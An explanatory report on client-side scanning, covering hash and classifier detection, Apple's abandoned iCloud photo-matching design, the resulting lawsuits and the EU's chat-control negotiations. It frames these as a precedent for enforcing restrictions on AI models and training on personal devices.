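# Client-side scanning as a precedent for enforcing AI restrictions on personal devices

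## What on-device inspection is and why it bears on AI

Client-side scanning is software on a person's phone or computer that checks content against a list or with a trained classifier and acts on a match. The "client" is the user's device, as opposed to the company's server. The software checks messages before the device encrypts them or after it decrypts them, while the content is readable. Most public debate about client-side scanning concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in messaging apps and photo storage.

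The technique can be used to detect more than photographs. Paul Rosenzweig's 2020 Lawfare essay, *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, called it "generalizable" to other kinds of behaviour that technology companies might want to detect. A government that banned certain AI models or training methods might try to enforce the ban by scanning the devices people already own. Such scanning would be a form of on-device enforcement, which means using software or hardware in a person's device to detect or prevent something the law or the device's maker forbids.

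### Where a scanner can sit

A picture sent from one phone to another can be inspected on the company's server, on the network along the way, or on either phone.

For a long time, companies usually scanned users' material on their servers. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique by fourteen cryptographers and security researchers, describes the process. The company picks a matching algorithm and gives it to a curator, which for American companies is usually the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The curator returns a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, which NCMEC began collecting in the early 2000s. When users upload pictures, the server compares each one with the list, and human reviewers may look at suspected matches before anything goes to the police. Scanning on the server suits the company because it has plenty of computing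 power there, can keep the list and the algorithm to itself, and can compare material across many accounts at once.

Scanning in transit happens mostly in workplaces. An employer puts a machine, often called a middlebox, between its staff and the internet to look for malware or leaking documents. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so many middleboxes decrypt it, read it and pass it on. This works because the employer also controls its staff's computers. A messaging company doesn't have that control over its customers' phones.

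End-to-end encryption closes off the first two places. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt the content, so the service in between cannot read it. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of 119 papers on moderating encrypted services, formally defines it a little more strictly: the operator must be unable to distinguish a message from random data, the recipient must be able to tell if anyone altered it, and the two ends must be able to confirm each other's identity. The definition also covers encrypted storage, where the sender and recipient are the same person. Access Now's *Why client-side scanning on encrypted platforms is a lose-lose proposition* notes that billions of people now use private messaging services of this kind, such as Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage.

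A server that handles only encrypted data cannot compare the content with a list. In 2014 the director of the FBI, James Comey, described the general problem for investigators as "going dark". Law enforcement agencies and child-safety groups later asked companies to stop extending end-to-end encryption until the companies had an equivalent way to find abuse material. According to Abelson and colleagues, various intelligence and police agencies lobbied from 2018 for scanning on the device. Rosenzweig called this "going around" encryption. The encryption stays intact, and the device inspects the content while it is still unencrypted.

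Much of the routine stays the same when scanning moves to the device. The curator still supplies a list, but the company now ships it to every device with ordinary software updates, and the comparison runs there. A second automatic check on a server may follow, and then a human review. A server can search only what people send to it, but software on a phone could also search a note that its owner never meant to send to anybody. The scanning system is also harder to keep secret, because at least part of the algorithm, together with the list or the classifier, sits on hardware in the user's hands.

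### Three ways of recognising content

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives the word "hello" a fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba. "Hello", which differs by one bit, gets a fingerprint that begins 185f8db3. A scanner that uses such hashes finds only exact copies of listed files, so it misses a listed photograph that someone has resized. It effectively never flags the wrong file, since Scheffler and Mayer put the chance of an accidental match at around 10⁻³⁸.

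A *perceptual hash* is meant to change little when a picture is re-saved or lightly edited. A toy version shrinks a picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for every square brighter than the average and 0 for every darker one, producing a string of 64 digits. Saving the same picture at lower quality perhaps flips two of the digits, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about half of them. The scanner declares a match when the number of differing digits falls below some threshold, say five. A higher threshold catches more edited copies but also flags more innocent pictures. The functions in real use, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, are more elaborate but involve the same trade-off. Scheffler and Mayer give false positive rates (the share of innocent items that a detector wrongly flags) from about 1 in 1,000 down to about 1 in 100 million,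 though the lower figure rests on a manufacturer's own claim.

A *classifier* does not need a known copy of what it is looking for. Developers train a model on examples of what they want to find and examples of what they don't, and the model then estimates whether a new item belongs to the category. A phone camera's face detector, for example, can find the face of a person it has never processed before because it has learned what faces have in common. Similarly, a classifier can flag an abuse picture that no curator has catalogued, which neither kind of hash can do unless the picture is a near-copy of a catalogued one. But classifiers also flag innocent items, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of them in the systems that Scheffler and Mayer surveyed. This range is a rough guide, and other classifiers could fall outside it, because the systems did many different jobs and the survey did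 not pick out the best of them.

The detection method also determines what people can dispute after a file is flagged. If the system matches cryptographic hashes, they can dispute whether the file belonged on the list. A classifier may flag a file that matches nothing on a list, which leaves them to dispute the score and the threshold someone chose.

### What happens on a match

The design of a scanning system also includes what the software does when it finds something. The digital-rights group EFF describes software that may refuse to send the message, notify the recipient or forward it to a third party, possibly without the user's knowledge. A useful way to sort the possible responses is by who learns what.

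If the software *reports*, somebody other than the user learns of the match, such as the company, a clearinghouse like NCMEC, the police, or a parent. Depending on the design, this outsider learns only that something matched, learns whose device it was on, or receives the item itself. Scheffler and Mayer call this "partial client privacy". Items in the set that the scanner flags, C, may lose their secrecy to the designated outsider, while the encryption still fully protects everything else. C is never quite the same as the set that the designers meant to catch, C̃, so a holiday photo flagged by mistake can also lose its secrecy.

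If the software *blocks* an item, it stops the user from sending, opening or saving it. No outsider has to learn anything, but the user learns that the item is on the list or resembles what the classifier looks for, which curators often want to keep secret. Of the possible responses, blocking also most directly affects people who have done nothing wrong, who can't send the picture and may have nobody to complain to.

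If the software *warns*, it shows a message and leaves the decision to the user. As long as the warning stays on the device, nobody else learns of the match. Scheffler and Mayer use the term "full client privacy" for designs that give no new information to any outsider, which include silent local blocking as well as such warnings.

The response designers choose tends to depend on the scanner's purpose. Nearly all the surveyed designs against spam and malware kept the result on the device, which makes sense because the user wants to be rid of those things too. Of the eight proposals that were mainly about child safety, two reported to an outsider, two did not, and four left the matter open. But Scheffler and Mayer point out that changing a small amount of code can turn a scanner that keeps its findings on the device into one that reports them.

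### Who decides that the scanner runs

Antivirus software scans a machine with its owner's consent. People install or keep it because they expect it to protect them, and they can usually remove it. Parental controls and workplace monitoring are less voluntary, because the parent or employer chooses them rather than the child or employee being monitored.

Default-on scanning comes with the device or the app and runs unless the user turns it off in the settings or, in some cases, gives up a service. Apple's 2021 plan, since withdrawn, would have checked photos on iPhones whose owners backed them up to its iCloud storage, so opting out would have meant giving up the backup. Such scanning is also voluntary, in the sense that the company chooses to do it. Policy debates often use "voluntary" in this sense, which can mislead readers who assume that the customer had a say.

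Legally required scanning takes the choice away from the company as well. Examples are the European Union's proposed detection orders, which would legally bind a service to search for abuse material, and Britain's move towards requiring detection software in phones and tablets. A law could require a scanner that only warns, without reporting anything, and a company could voluntarily run one that reports to the police. An objection to compulsion is therefore different from an objection to reporting, though the two are often raised together.

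### AI models on personal computers

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. During *training*, the developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The computation that does this is called a *training run*. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

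*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, for instance on radiological images so that it reads scans better. It needs far less computation than the original training. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. *Inference* is running the finished model to get outputs, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. It doesn't change the model's weights.

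Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and fine-tune these "open-weight" models. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them, held more than three million public models by the end of November 2026, including over 170,000 derived from a single Chinese family, Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

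Many of these models are too big for a home computer, but the ones that fit are capable. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months before, though it cautioned that small models often look better on benchmarks than in real use. Epoch AI later estimated that the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January 2026. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a downloadable model light enough for one computer, according to Dent (2026) in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. In November Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion weights and runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Faisal (2026) in *Thinking Machines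 Ships Inkling 2 Mini*. Compression makes this possible, because 26 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes at two bytes each but 13 gigabytes at half a byte each, a common compressed size.

AI policy faces a problem similar to the one posed by encryption. When people use a model over the internet, the provider can monitor their use and refuse some requests. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) argues that regulators have built their plans around that point of control and lose it when the model runs offline on a personal computer, under the user's own settings. Taking the files off a hosting site deters casual users but doesn't restore that control because, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The parallel is imperfect, since an encrypted message still passes through a company's servers, while a downloaded model may never contact a server again.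 If anything, this makes the device more important, because it may be the only place left to enforce a rule against a model already in circulation.

### The question in two parts

The first part is whether mandated inspection could technically be applied to AI models or training at all. Scanners for AI software exist. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes one that searches work computers for AI agents the employer has not approved. The median scan took about 0.15 seconds, and hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day, so processor time is unlikely to be the obstacle. But those figures don't measure accuracy, and the machines belong to an employer who wants the scan. A state that banned a particular model would need to recognise its weights, including compressed or fine-tuned versions, on the computers of people who may prefer to keep them. A ban on training is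 harder to express as a list of banned files, because the weights that a training run will produce don't exist yet. The detector would have to recognise the activity of training, perhaps from telemetry, the measurements that hardware and software report about their own operation.

The second part is whether the objections to scanning for abuse images also apply to scanning for AI models. Some objections are about the content. People keep intimate photographs and private conversations on their phones, and a false alarm can expose them to a stranger. A false alarm about a 13-gigabyte file of model weights would probably expose much less. Other objections are about the scanning system, such as a list that users can't inspect or an update that can change what is scanned for overnight, and these don't obviously depend on the type of content. The case for scanning is also weaker for AI models in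 one respect. Abuse images are illegal almost everywhere and have no innocent use for an ordinary owner, but a model could be lawful when somebody downloads it, banned a year later, and still lawful in a neighboring country, and most of the people who have it may be using it to write code.

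## Apple's plan to match photos on the iPhone, and its withdrawal

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones and iPads would check photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo library, for known child abuse images. It planned to start in the United States later that year. Other companies already scanned photos on their servers. Apple argued that its method would intrude less, because the company would learn about a photo only if it matched a known abuse image and the account held a collection of such images. Apple never launched the system, but it published the design in unusual detail.

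### From photo to safety voucher

The check would have begun with NeuralHash, Apple's own perceptual hash. Asecuritysite's *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) describes it as picking out an image's key features. A neural network expresses these features as a list of numbers, which the software turns into a string of bits, the image's fingerprint. Apple's technical summary, *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), gives the example of a colour photograph and its black-and-white copy, which share a fingerprint. Apple's cryptography could test only for identical fingerprints, so NeuralHash had to produce the same fingerprint after cropping, resizing and similar edits.

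NeuralHash only detects whether one picture is a copy of another. It is not a classifier, and Apple did not train it on abuse images. A parent's new photo of a child in the bath would therefore not have matched anything on the list, barring an accidental collision.

NCMEC and other child-safety organisations were to supply the list of fingerprints, because Apple does not have the pictures needed to compute them. The technology blog Educated Guesswork explains that Apple would then have "blinded" each fingerprint, scrambling it with a key that only Apple held, and stored the results in a table on the phone. An owner who extracted the table could not have read the list or tested a picture against it.

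The next step was to compare the phone's fingerprints with Apple's list while keeping each side's data secret from the other. *Private set intersection* is a family of techniques that let two parties find out which items they have in common without revealing the rest. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, designed a variant in which even the matches stay hidden from the phone's user.

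A toy version uses small whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. Suppose a listed image has the fingerprint 5 and Apple's secret number is 3. Apple computes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, and puts 10 in the table on every phone. When the owner uploads a photo, the phone looks up the table entry at the position for that photo's fingerprint. It then picks a random number, say 7, raises the photo's fingerprint to the 7th power, and sends the result to Apple. It also raises the table entry, 10, to the 7th power and uses that result as the key to lock a box. Apple receives the box and the first result, but not the key. To try to open the box, Apple cubes the number it received.

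| Step | Photo with fingerprint 5 (listed) | Photo with fingerprint 6 (not listed) |
|---|---|---|
| Number the phone sends | 17 | 3 |
| Key the phone uses to lock the box | 14 | 14 |
| Key Apple computes | 14 | 4 |
| Does the box open? | Yes | No |

The keys agree for the listed photo because cubing 5 and then taking the 7th power gives the same answer as doing it in the opposite order. For the other photo, the phone's key comes from 5 and Apple's comes from 6, so they disagree. The phone goes through the same steps in both cases. Without Apple's secret number, nobody holding the phone can tell whether the 10 in the table came from 5, 6 or another number. In this toy example, someone could try every possible secret in a minute, but the real protocol uses numbers far too large for that and adds more random masking.

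### Why a single match would not have been enough

Each photo would have gone to iCloud with an encrypted file that Apple called a *safety voucher*, whether or not the photo matched. The voucher contained the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. Private set intersection controlled only the outer layer of encryption. Apple needed another key to open the inner layer, and the phone split that key into pieces and spread them across the vouchers.

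The splitting method is *threshold secret sharing*. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two shares should be enough to recover it. The designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and hands out points on it as shares, such as (1, 11) and (2, 15). Someone with only one point can draw a line through it to any place on the axis, so the secret could still be any number. A second point fixes the line and shows that it crosses the axis at 7. To require three or more shares, the designer uses a curve that takes that many points to fix. Apple's own example was a secret split into a thousand shares, of which any ten would recover it and any nine would reveal nothing.

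Apple expected to set its first threshold at 30 matching photos. It chose this number to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion, by its own estimate. Apple could not have opened the outer layer of vouchers for non-matching photos, so those vouchers would never have yielded a usable share. Past the threshold, Apple could have opened the vouchers for the matching photos but no others. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that the protocol reveals the matches only if there are more of them than a set number.

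An account with four matches would have stayed locked, but Apple might still have noticed that four outer layers had opened, and so learned something about the user. To hide the count, the phone would have replaced some real vouchers with synthetic ones containing only noise. Apple's servers could not have told the synthetic vouchers from real matches until the real matches passed the threshold.

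Apple's servers would then have compared the low-resolution copies with the list again, using a second, independent perceptual hash. Apple added this step in case somebody had doctored innocent pictures to fool NeuralHash. Next, human reviewers at Apple would have looked at the copies. They would have closed the account and sent a report to NCMEC, which works with the police, only if they confirmed abuse material. The account's owner could have appealed to have it reinstated.

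### The safeguards Apple promised

Apple told users in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that the system would check only photos bound for iCloud and those already stored there. The software that called the matching code imposed this limit, but NeuralHash itself can compute a fingerprint for any picture on a phone, whether or not it is going to iCloud.

Apple also planned to discard any fingerprint that did not appear in the lists of at least two child-safety organisations working under different governments. In a longer review of how its system might fail, Apple (2021) admitted that it could not check the contents of these lists, and that they might include images that did not show child abuse, through error or coercion. The two-country rule was its main technical safeguard, though how much protection it offers depends on which organisations take part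 and how independent they are. As a second safeguard, Apple told the human reviewers to judge for themselves whether a picture showed child abuse, so they should have rejected a political cartoon that somebody had slipped onto a list.

Every user worldwide would have received the same list inside the same signed copy of the operating system, so Apple could not have secretly sent a different one to a dissident's phone. Apple would have published a short fingerprint of the encrypted list, which owners could have compared with the one shown in their phone's settings. This check would have proved that two people had the same list, but not that Apple had compiled it properly, so Apple proposed that outside auditors visit its premises and confirm that it had used only entries the organisations had in common.

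Apple wrote of its photo-matching system that "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it", and noted that it had refused other demands to weaken its users' privacy. It also said that the system's design spared users from having to trust Apple. That is fairly accurate for the cryptography but not at all for this promise, which depends on what Apple's management decides and what the law in each country allows.

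Apple made some of these commitments firmer within days. In the first version of its FAQ, which MacRumors' *Apple Publishes FAQ to Address Concerns About CSAM Detection and Messages Scanning* (2021) reproduced on 9 August, Apple said that "child safety organizations" had validated the images. In the revised version, it changed this to at least two organizations, and added elsewhere that they must come from separate jurisdictions. Apple may have intended this rule from the start and only written it down once people asked.

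### The nudity warning, which did ship

On the same day, Apple announced a feature for its Messages app that many people mistook for part of the photo check. The feature uses a classifier on the phone to estimate whether a picture is sexually explicit. If a child is about to view or send such a picture, the phone blurs it and asks whether the child wants to go on. Under the original plan, parents had to turn the feature on, and could choose to be notified if a child under 13 went ahead after two warnings. The second warning told the child about the notification.

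The feature does not compare images with a list of abuse images, and it sends no information to Apple or the police. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, conceded that launching the two features together had been a mistake of presentation, because people connected them and "got very scared" (MacRumors, *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features*, 2021).

Critics had separate objections to the warning. In an open letter to Apple, the ACLU (2021) and other civil-liberties groups argued that nudity classifiers often flag art and health information. They also pointed out that the adult in charge of a family account may be an abuser or hostile to a gay or transgender child.

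Apple released the warning in December 2021 as Communication Safety. It later turned the feature on by default for child accounts and extended it to video and to other ways of sharing pictures, such as AirDrop. A related option lets adults blur unwanted nude images. Apple therefore kept inspecting content on its customers' phones after it abandoned the photo check, which, unlike these features, could have led to a report to an outsider.

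### Protest, delay and abandonment

Opposition to the photo check began almost at once. On 10 August, Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) criticised Apple for making strong privacy claims without mechanisms that would hold it to them. It argued that better cryptography could fix only part of the problem. Three days later Apple published its long review, with the plan for outside audits, which MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) described as an attempt to address the concerns. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported that by 18 August a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software and another person had made two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied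 that this was not the final version.

The open letter followed on 19 August. More than 90 organisations signed it, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021), including some from Nigeria and Nepal as well as the United States and Europe. Their main argument against the photo check, which did not depend on any flaw in the cryptography, was that once Apple had built the capability, governments would press it to look for other pictures, such as images of protests or human rights abuses, or unflattering photos of politicians. The same governments might then ask Apple to check all the photos on a phone rather than only those going to iCloud. Apple's safeguards partly addressed the first fear. Apple could offer little more than a promise against the second, because an operating system update could remove the iCloud restriction for everyone at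 once.

Apple postponed the system in September 2021, within weeks of announcing it, and abandoned it in December 2022. The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* links the delay to warnings that a scanner built for one use could later be used for other purposes.

### The reasons Apple gave in 2023

Apple gave its fullest explanation eight months after abandoning the plan, when a campaigner asked for one. Gardner (2023), who heads the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that Apple had "quietly killed" a plan that could have removed millions of abuse images from iCloud. She asked the company to detect and report such images, and to give users a proper way to report them. She warned that her group would go public within a week.

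Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied the next day. He wrote that Apple had consulted child-safety advocates, human rights groups and security specialists, and had concluded that it could not implement the scheme "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". He argued that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves, when the number of breaches worldwide had more than tripled in eight years. Looking for one type of content would also invite demands to look for others, including in encrypted messages, and a scanner built for one government might need new versions for others. He asked how users could be sure that nobody had repurposed the tool for political monitoring or religious persecution. He also noted that scanners make mistakes, and that other platforms had flagged parents for sharing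 ordinary pictures of their babies.

Of these reasons, the one about baby pictures fits the 2021 design least well. NeuralHash matched copies of catalogued images, as Apple told worried parents at the time, so the example is really evidence against classifiers that look for new material. The point about data thieves is plausible but poorly supported, since Neuenschwander described no particular attack that the design would have allowed.

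The worry about expansion is the strongest, and civil-liberties groups had raised it two years earlier. In 2021 Apple answered that it would refuse demands to expand the scanning. By 2023 it was treating the scanner's existence as a risk, which suggests that it no longer thought a promise to refuse was enough, though it does not say so outright in its reply to Gardner. Apple also does not mention the NeuralHash collisions there, and a technically better hash would not have met the objection it was now raising.

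### Lawsuits for not scanning

After Apple dropped the scanner it had announced, it came under attack for not scanning. Eric Goldman, an American law professor, thinks the reversal made this certain, because Apple had shown governments and victims that it was willing to do what they wanted. Goldman's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026) discusses *Amy v. Apple*, the larger of the two main cases.

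Survivors of childhood abuse sued Apple in a federal court in California in December 2024, on behalf of a potential group of 2,680 people. They first sought $1.2 billion, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hit With $1.2B Lawsuit Over Abandoned CSAM Detection System* (2024), and later estimated the damages at up to $32.8 billion. They said that images of their abuse were still circulating on iCloud, and that Apple's failure to use any known detection tool made iCloud a defective product.

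Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026 and barred the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. She relied on Section 230, part of a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users create. The plaintiffs had argued that the missing scanner was a fault in the product rather than a failure to police content. Wise rejected that distinction because a tool that detects abuse images has to examine what users have stored, and choosing whether to use one is a decision about moderating content. She ruled that Apple's general knowledge that people used iCloud for abuse images did not change this. She also found that Apple had not broken its duty to report such images to NCMEC, because that duty covers only images a company has identified.

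She was plainly unhappy with the result, writing that no law stops companies from scanning or obliges them to, and that if lawmakers want it done "they must require it under the law". Goldman objects that she gave too little attention to the risks. The opinion mentions encryption only twice, and he thinks forcing Apple to scan private files would create a dangerous tool for hostile governments and others. The ruling doesn't settle that disagreement, because immunity under Section 230 meant the court didn't have to decide whether the 2021 system would have been safe or effective. The plaintiffs' lawyer, James Marsh, said the plaintiffs were considering an appeal, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *躲过328亿美元天价赔偿* (2026).

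West Virginia's attorney general brought the other case in a state court in February 2026. The state argues that Apple designed iCloud negligently, created a public nuisance and misled consumers about its efforts against abuse material. It objects to Apple's abandonment of its detection tools and to the end-to-end encryption that Apple now offers for iCloud data. The attorney general's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials* contrasts the 267 reports that Apple made to NCMEC in 2023 with Google's 1.47 million and Meta's 30.6 million. A company that does not scan will file few reports whatever its customers store, so the figures are better evidence of Apple's policy than of how much abuse material iCloud holds. The state also quotes an internal Apple message that called the company the "greatest platform for distributing child porn".

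Apple tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that it was acting under a federal officer when it reported abuse images to NCMEC, as federal law requires. Judge Robert Chambers rejected this argument on 7 July 2026 and sent the case back to state court. He held in the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) that a company does not carry out the government's work merely by obeying the law. He noted that the reporting statute expressly exempts providers from any duty to search for abuse material. The police, by contrast, need a warrant to open files that people keep in private cloud storage.

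That contrast would matter if Congress adopted Judge Wise's suggestion. A company that scans by its own choice is a private party searching its own service. If a statute ordered the search, a defendant could argue that the company was acting on the government's behalf and therefore needed a warrant.

The July order decided only which court should hear West Virginia's claims, and Apple has filed a notice of appeal. On the claims themselves, Apple argues that federal law overrides any state rule that would make it search its customers' content, according to a Legal Newsline report on Apple's court filing.

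## The EU's detection orders and the retreat from encrypted messages

Apple could abandon its scanner because nobody had required it to build one. In May 2022, while Apple's plan was on hold, the European Commission proposed a law that could have compelled messaging companies to search their users' messages, including encrypted ones. The proposal is usually called the CSA Regulation, after "child sexual abuse", and its opponents call it "chat control". It can pass only if the elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, agree on a text, which they have not done in more than four years.

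### From risk assessment to detection order

The Commission presented the draft as a response to the rapid growth of abuse material online and the failure of voluntary scanning to deal with it, according to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025). The draft covered messaging services and hosting services such as cloud storage. A company would have had to assess how people might misuse its service to share abuse material or approach children, then take steps to reduce the risk. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could have asked a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order compelling the company to search the service.

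An order could have covered up to three targets. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) defines them as known material (images already confirmed and available for matching), new material (images not yet in any database) and grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them). Perceptual hashes can find known material, but the other two need classifiers.

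Under the Commission's position, as described in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the company would have searched the content of all its users, not only suspects. The draft did not exempt end-to-end encrypted services. It let companies choose the technique, but a company whose servers handle only encrypted data has few options besides checking messages on the user's phone or no longer offering that kind of encryption. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) accordingly describes the original draft as including client-side scanning.

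### Parliament narrows the orders and governments drop them

Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. It kept compulsory detection orders, but only against users under suspicion, with a judge's approval, for a limited time and as a last resort. It rejected any scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages.

The governments needed two more years to reach a common position. A different country chairs the Council every six months, and seven in a row failed to broker an agreement, according to EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026). Part of the difficulty was legal. The Council's own lawyers gave a written opinion in April 2023, and Meister reports that they consider it unlawful to scan communications without suspicion. Their view is harder to dismiss than a campaigner's because they work for the governments that were trying to pass the law, although only the EU's courts could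 settle the matter.

The voting rules also helped the opponents. A law of this kind needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so four or more states with over 35% of the population can block it. Germany has nearly 19%, more than half of what a blocking group needs.

Denmark tried to revive compulsory detection orders that again covered encrypted services when it took over the EU Council presidency in July 2025. Countries that had backed the earlier Belgian and Hungarian drafts welcomed the attempt, according to Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material online*. Several others strongly opposed it. Pingen names Germany in particular and says concerns about data protection and mass surveillance made agreement impossible. Denmark gave up on compulsory scanning that autumn, and on 26 November 2025 the governments agreed on a text without detection orders.

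The Council's text still required companies to assess risks, and it let national authorities order them to remove or block illegal content. It sorted services into three risk categories, and those in the highest could be required to help develop technology to reduce the risk. It also made voluntary scanning permanently legal. Parliament and the Council had both rejected the Commission's plan, but they entered negotiations with different replacements for it.

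| | Commission, May 2022 | Parliament, November 2023 | Council, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an authority force a company to scan? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whose content does the company search? | All users | Users under suspicion | All users, if the company chooses |
| Who approves the search? | A court or independent administrative body | A judge | Nobody has to order it |
| Does it cover end-to-end encrypted messages? | Yes | No | No |

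### The temporary law on voluntary scanning

In the EU, companies need a special law even to scan messages voluntarily. The ePrivacy Directive, from 2002, protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. It originally covered telephone companies and similar providers, but not webmail or messaging apps. On 21 December 2020, a new legal definition extended it to these services, and the scanning that some of them had done for years lost its legal basis.

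An interim regulation fixed this from August 2021 by suspending two of the directive's confidentiality rules for companies looking for child abuse. It did not require companies to scan. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo as the companies that use the exemption. The EU extended the regulation once, to 3 April 2026, because the permanent law was not ready. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years.

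This time Parliament resisted. On 11 March 2026 it voted 458 to 103 to amend the extension, as the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records. The amendments would have significantly limited what companies could scan. Two rounds of talks with the Council failed within a week, and on 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern the same day, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The exemption lapsed on 3 April. Meister reports that some large companies kept scanning, although it was now illegal.

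The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress note from 22 June, suggested that the Council adopt the expired rules as its own position, even though Parliament had just voted them down. The note called this "without precedent in the present circumstances". Governments backed the idea on 26 June, according to Tar's *EU countries back reviving expired temporary rules on child sexual abuse material* (2026).

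The move sent the file to a second reading, where Parliament can reject or amend the Council's text only with a majority of all its members, including those who are absent. Parliament has 720 seats, so opponents needed 361 votes, 50 more than the 311 that had defeated the extension in March.

Parliament voted on 9 July to amend Articles 1 and 3 of the text but did not reject it, according to a Council of the European Union information note. The Council adopted the amended law on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*. It is now Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 and applies until 3 April 2028.

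The final text, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), permits searches for known material, new material and grooming. A person must confirm a suspected new image or grooming conversation before the company reports it. The law does not apply to communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". Parliament very probably added this exclusion, because it appears in Articles 1 and 3, the two that Parliament amended.

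The three tenses matter for client-side scanning. Without "will be", a company could argue that a message scanned on the sender's phone before encryption is not yet an encrypted message. "Has been" rules out the equivalent argument for a scanner on the recipient's phone. The exclusion does not itself ban client-side scanning, but it leaves the ordinary confidentiality rules in force for encrypted messages, so a company would need some other legal basis to scan them.

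### What the negotiators agreed about encryption in 2026

On 9 December 2025, Parliament, the Council and the Commission began *trilogues*, meetings to merge their versions of the permanent law into one. By the summer they had provisionally agreed on most of it, including reporting duties, penalties and nearly all the rules for a new EU Centre that would support the work.

Accounts of the deal on encryption differ. Meister, citing a Council draft from May, reports a provisional agreement to exclude encrypted content from the law, and concludes that this should rule out client-side scanning. The Council's June note places encrypted communications within the law's scope, but states that companies have no duty to decrypt data or "create access to end-to-end encrypted data". It adds that the law does not weaken or circumvent cybersecurity measures.

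The two accounts may have much the same effect in practice. An encrypted messaging service might have to assess its risks and take other precautions, but no authority could order it to open messages. The June wording is still weaker than the interim law's, which uses three tenses. Supporters of client-side scanning have long argued that it leaves encryption intact, so in their view a scanner on the phone decrypts nothing. The word "circumvent" weakens their argument because such a scanner goes around encryption, but a court might have to decide.

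Ireland, which had taken over the Council presidency in July, reopened the question at the end of November. It proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the permanent rules on voluntary scanning, according to a leaked document that Reuter describes. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Scanning would be voluntary, so each company could decide whether to put a scanner on its users' phones.

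### The dispute over untargeted scanning

Most of the remaining argument concerns private messages and files that companies can already read. Parliament would allow compulsory searches, but only of particular users. The Council opposes making searches compulsory, but wants companies to remain free to search everybody. People who worry mainly about state power might prefer the Council's version, while those who worry about how many innocent people a company scans would prefer Parliament's.

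In May and June, the Council's negotiators offered a compromise that treated public and private content differently. Authorities could order searches of public material fairly easily, but orders concerning private material would have to target specific users. Companies could also search private material voluntarily if they notified the EU Centre, and national authorities could suspend those searches. Parliament remained very critical of the voluntary searches, even for known images.

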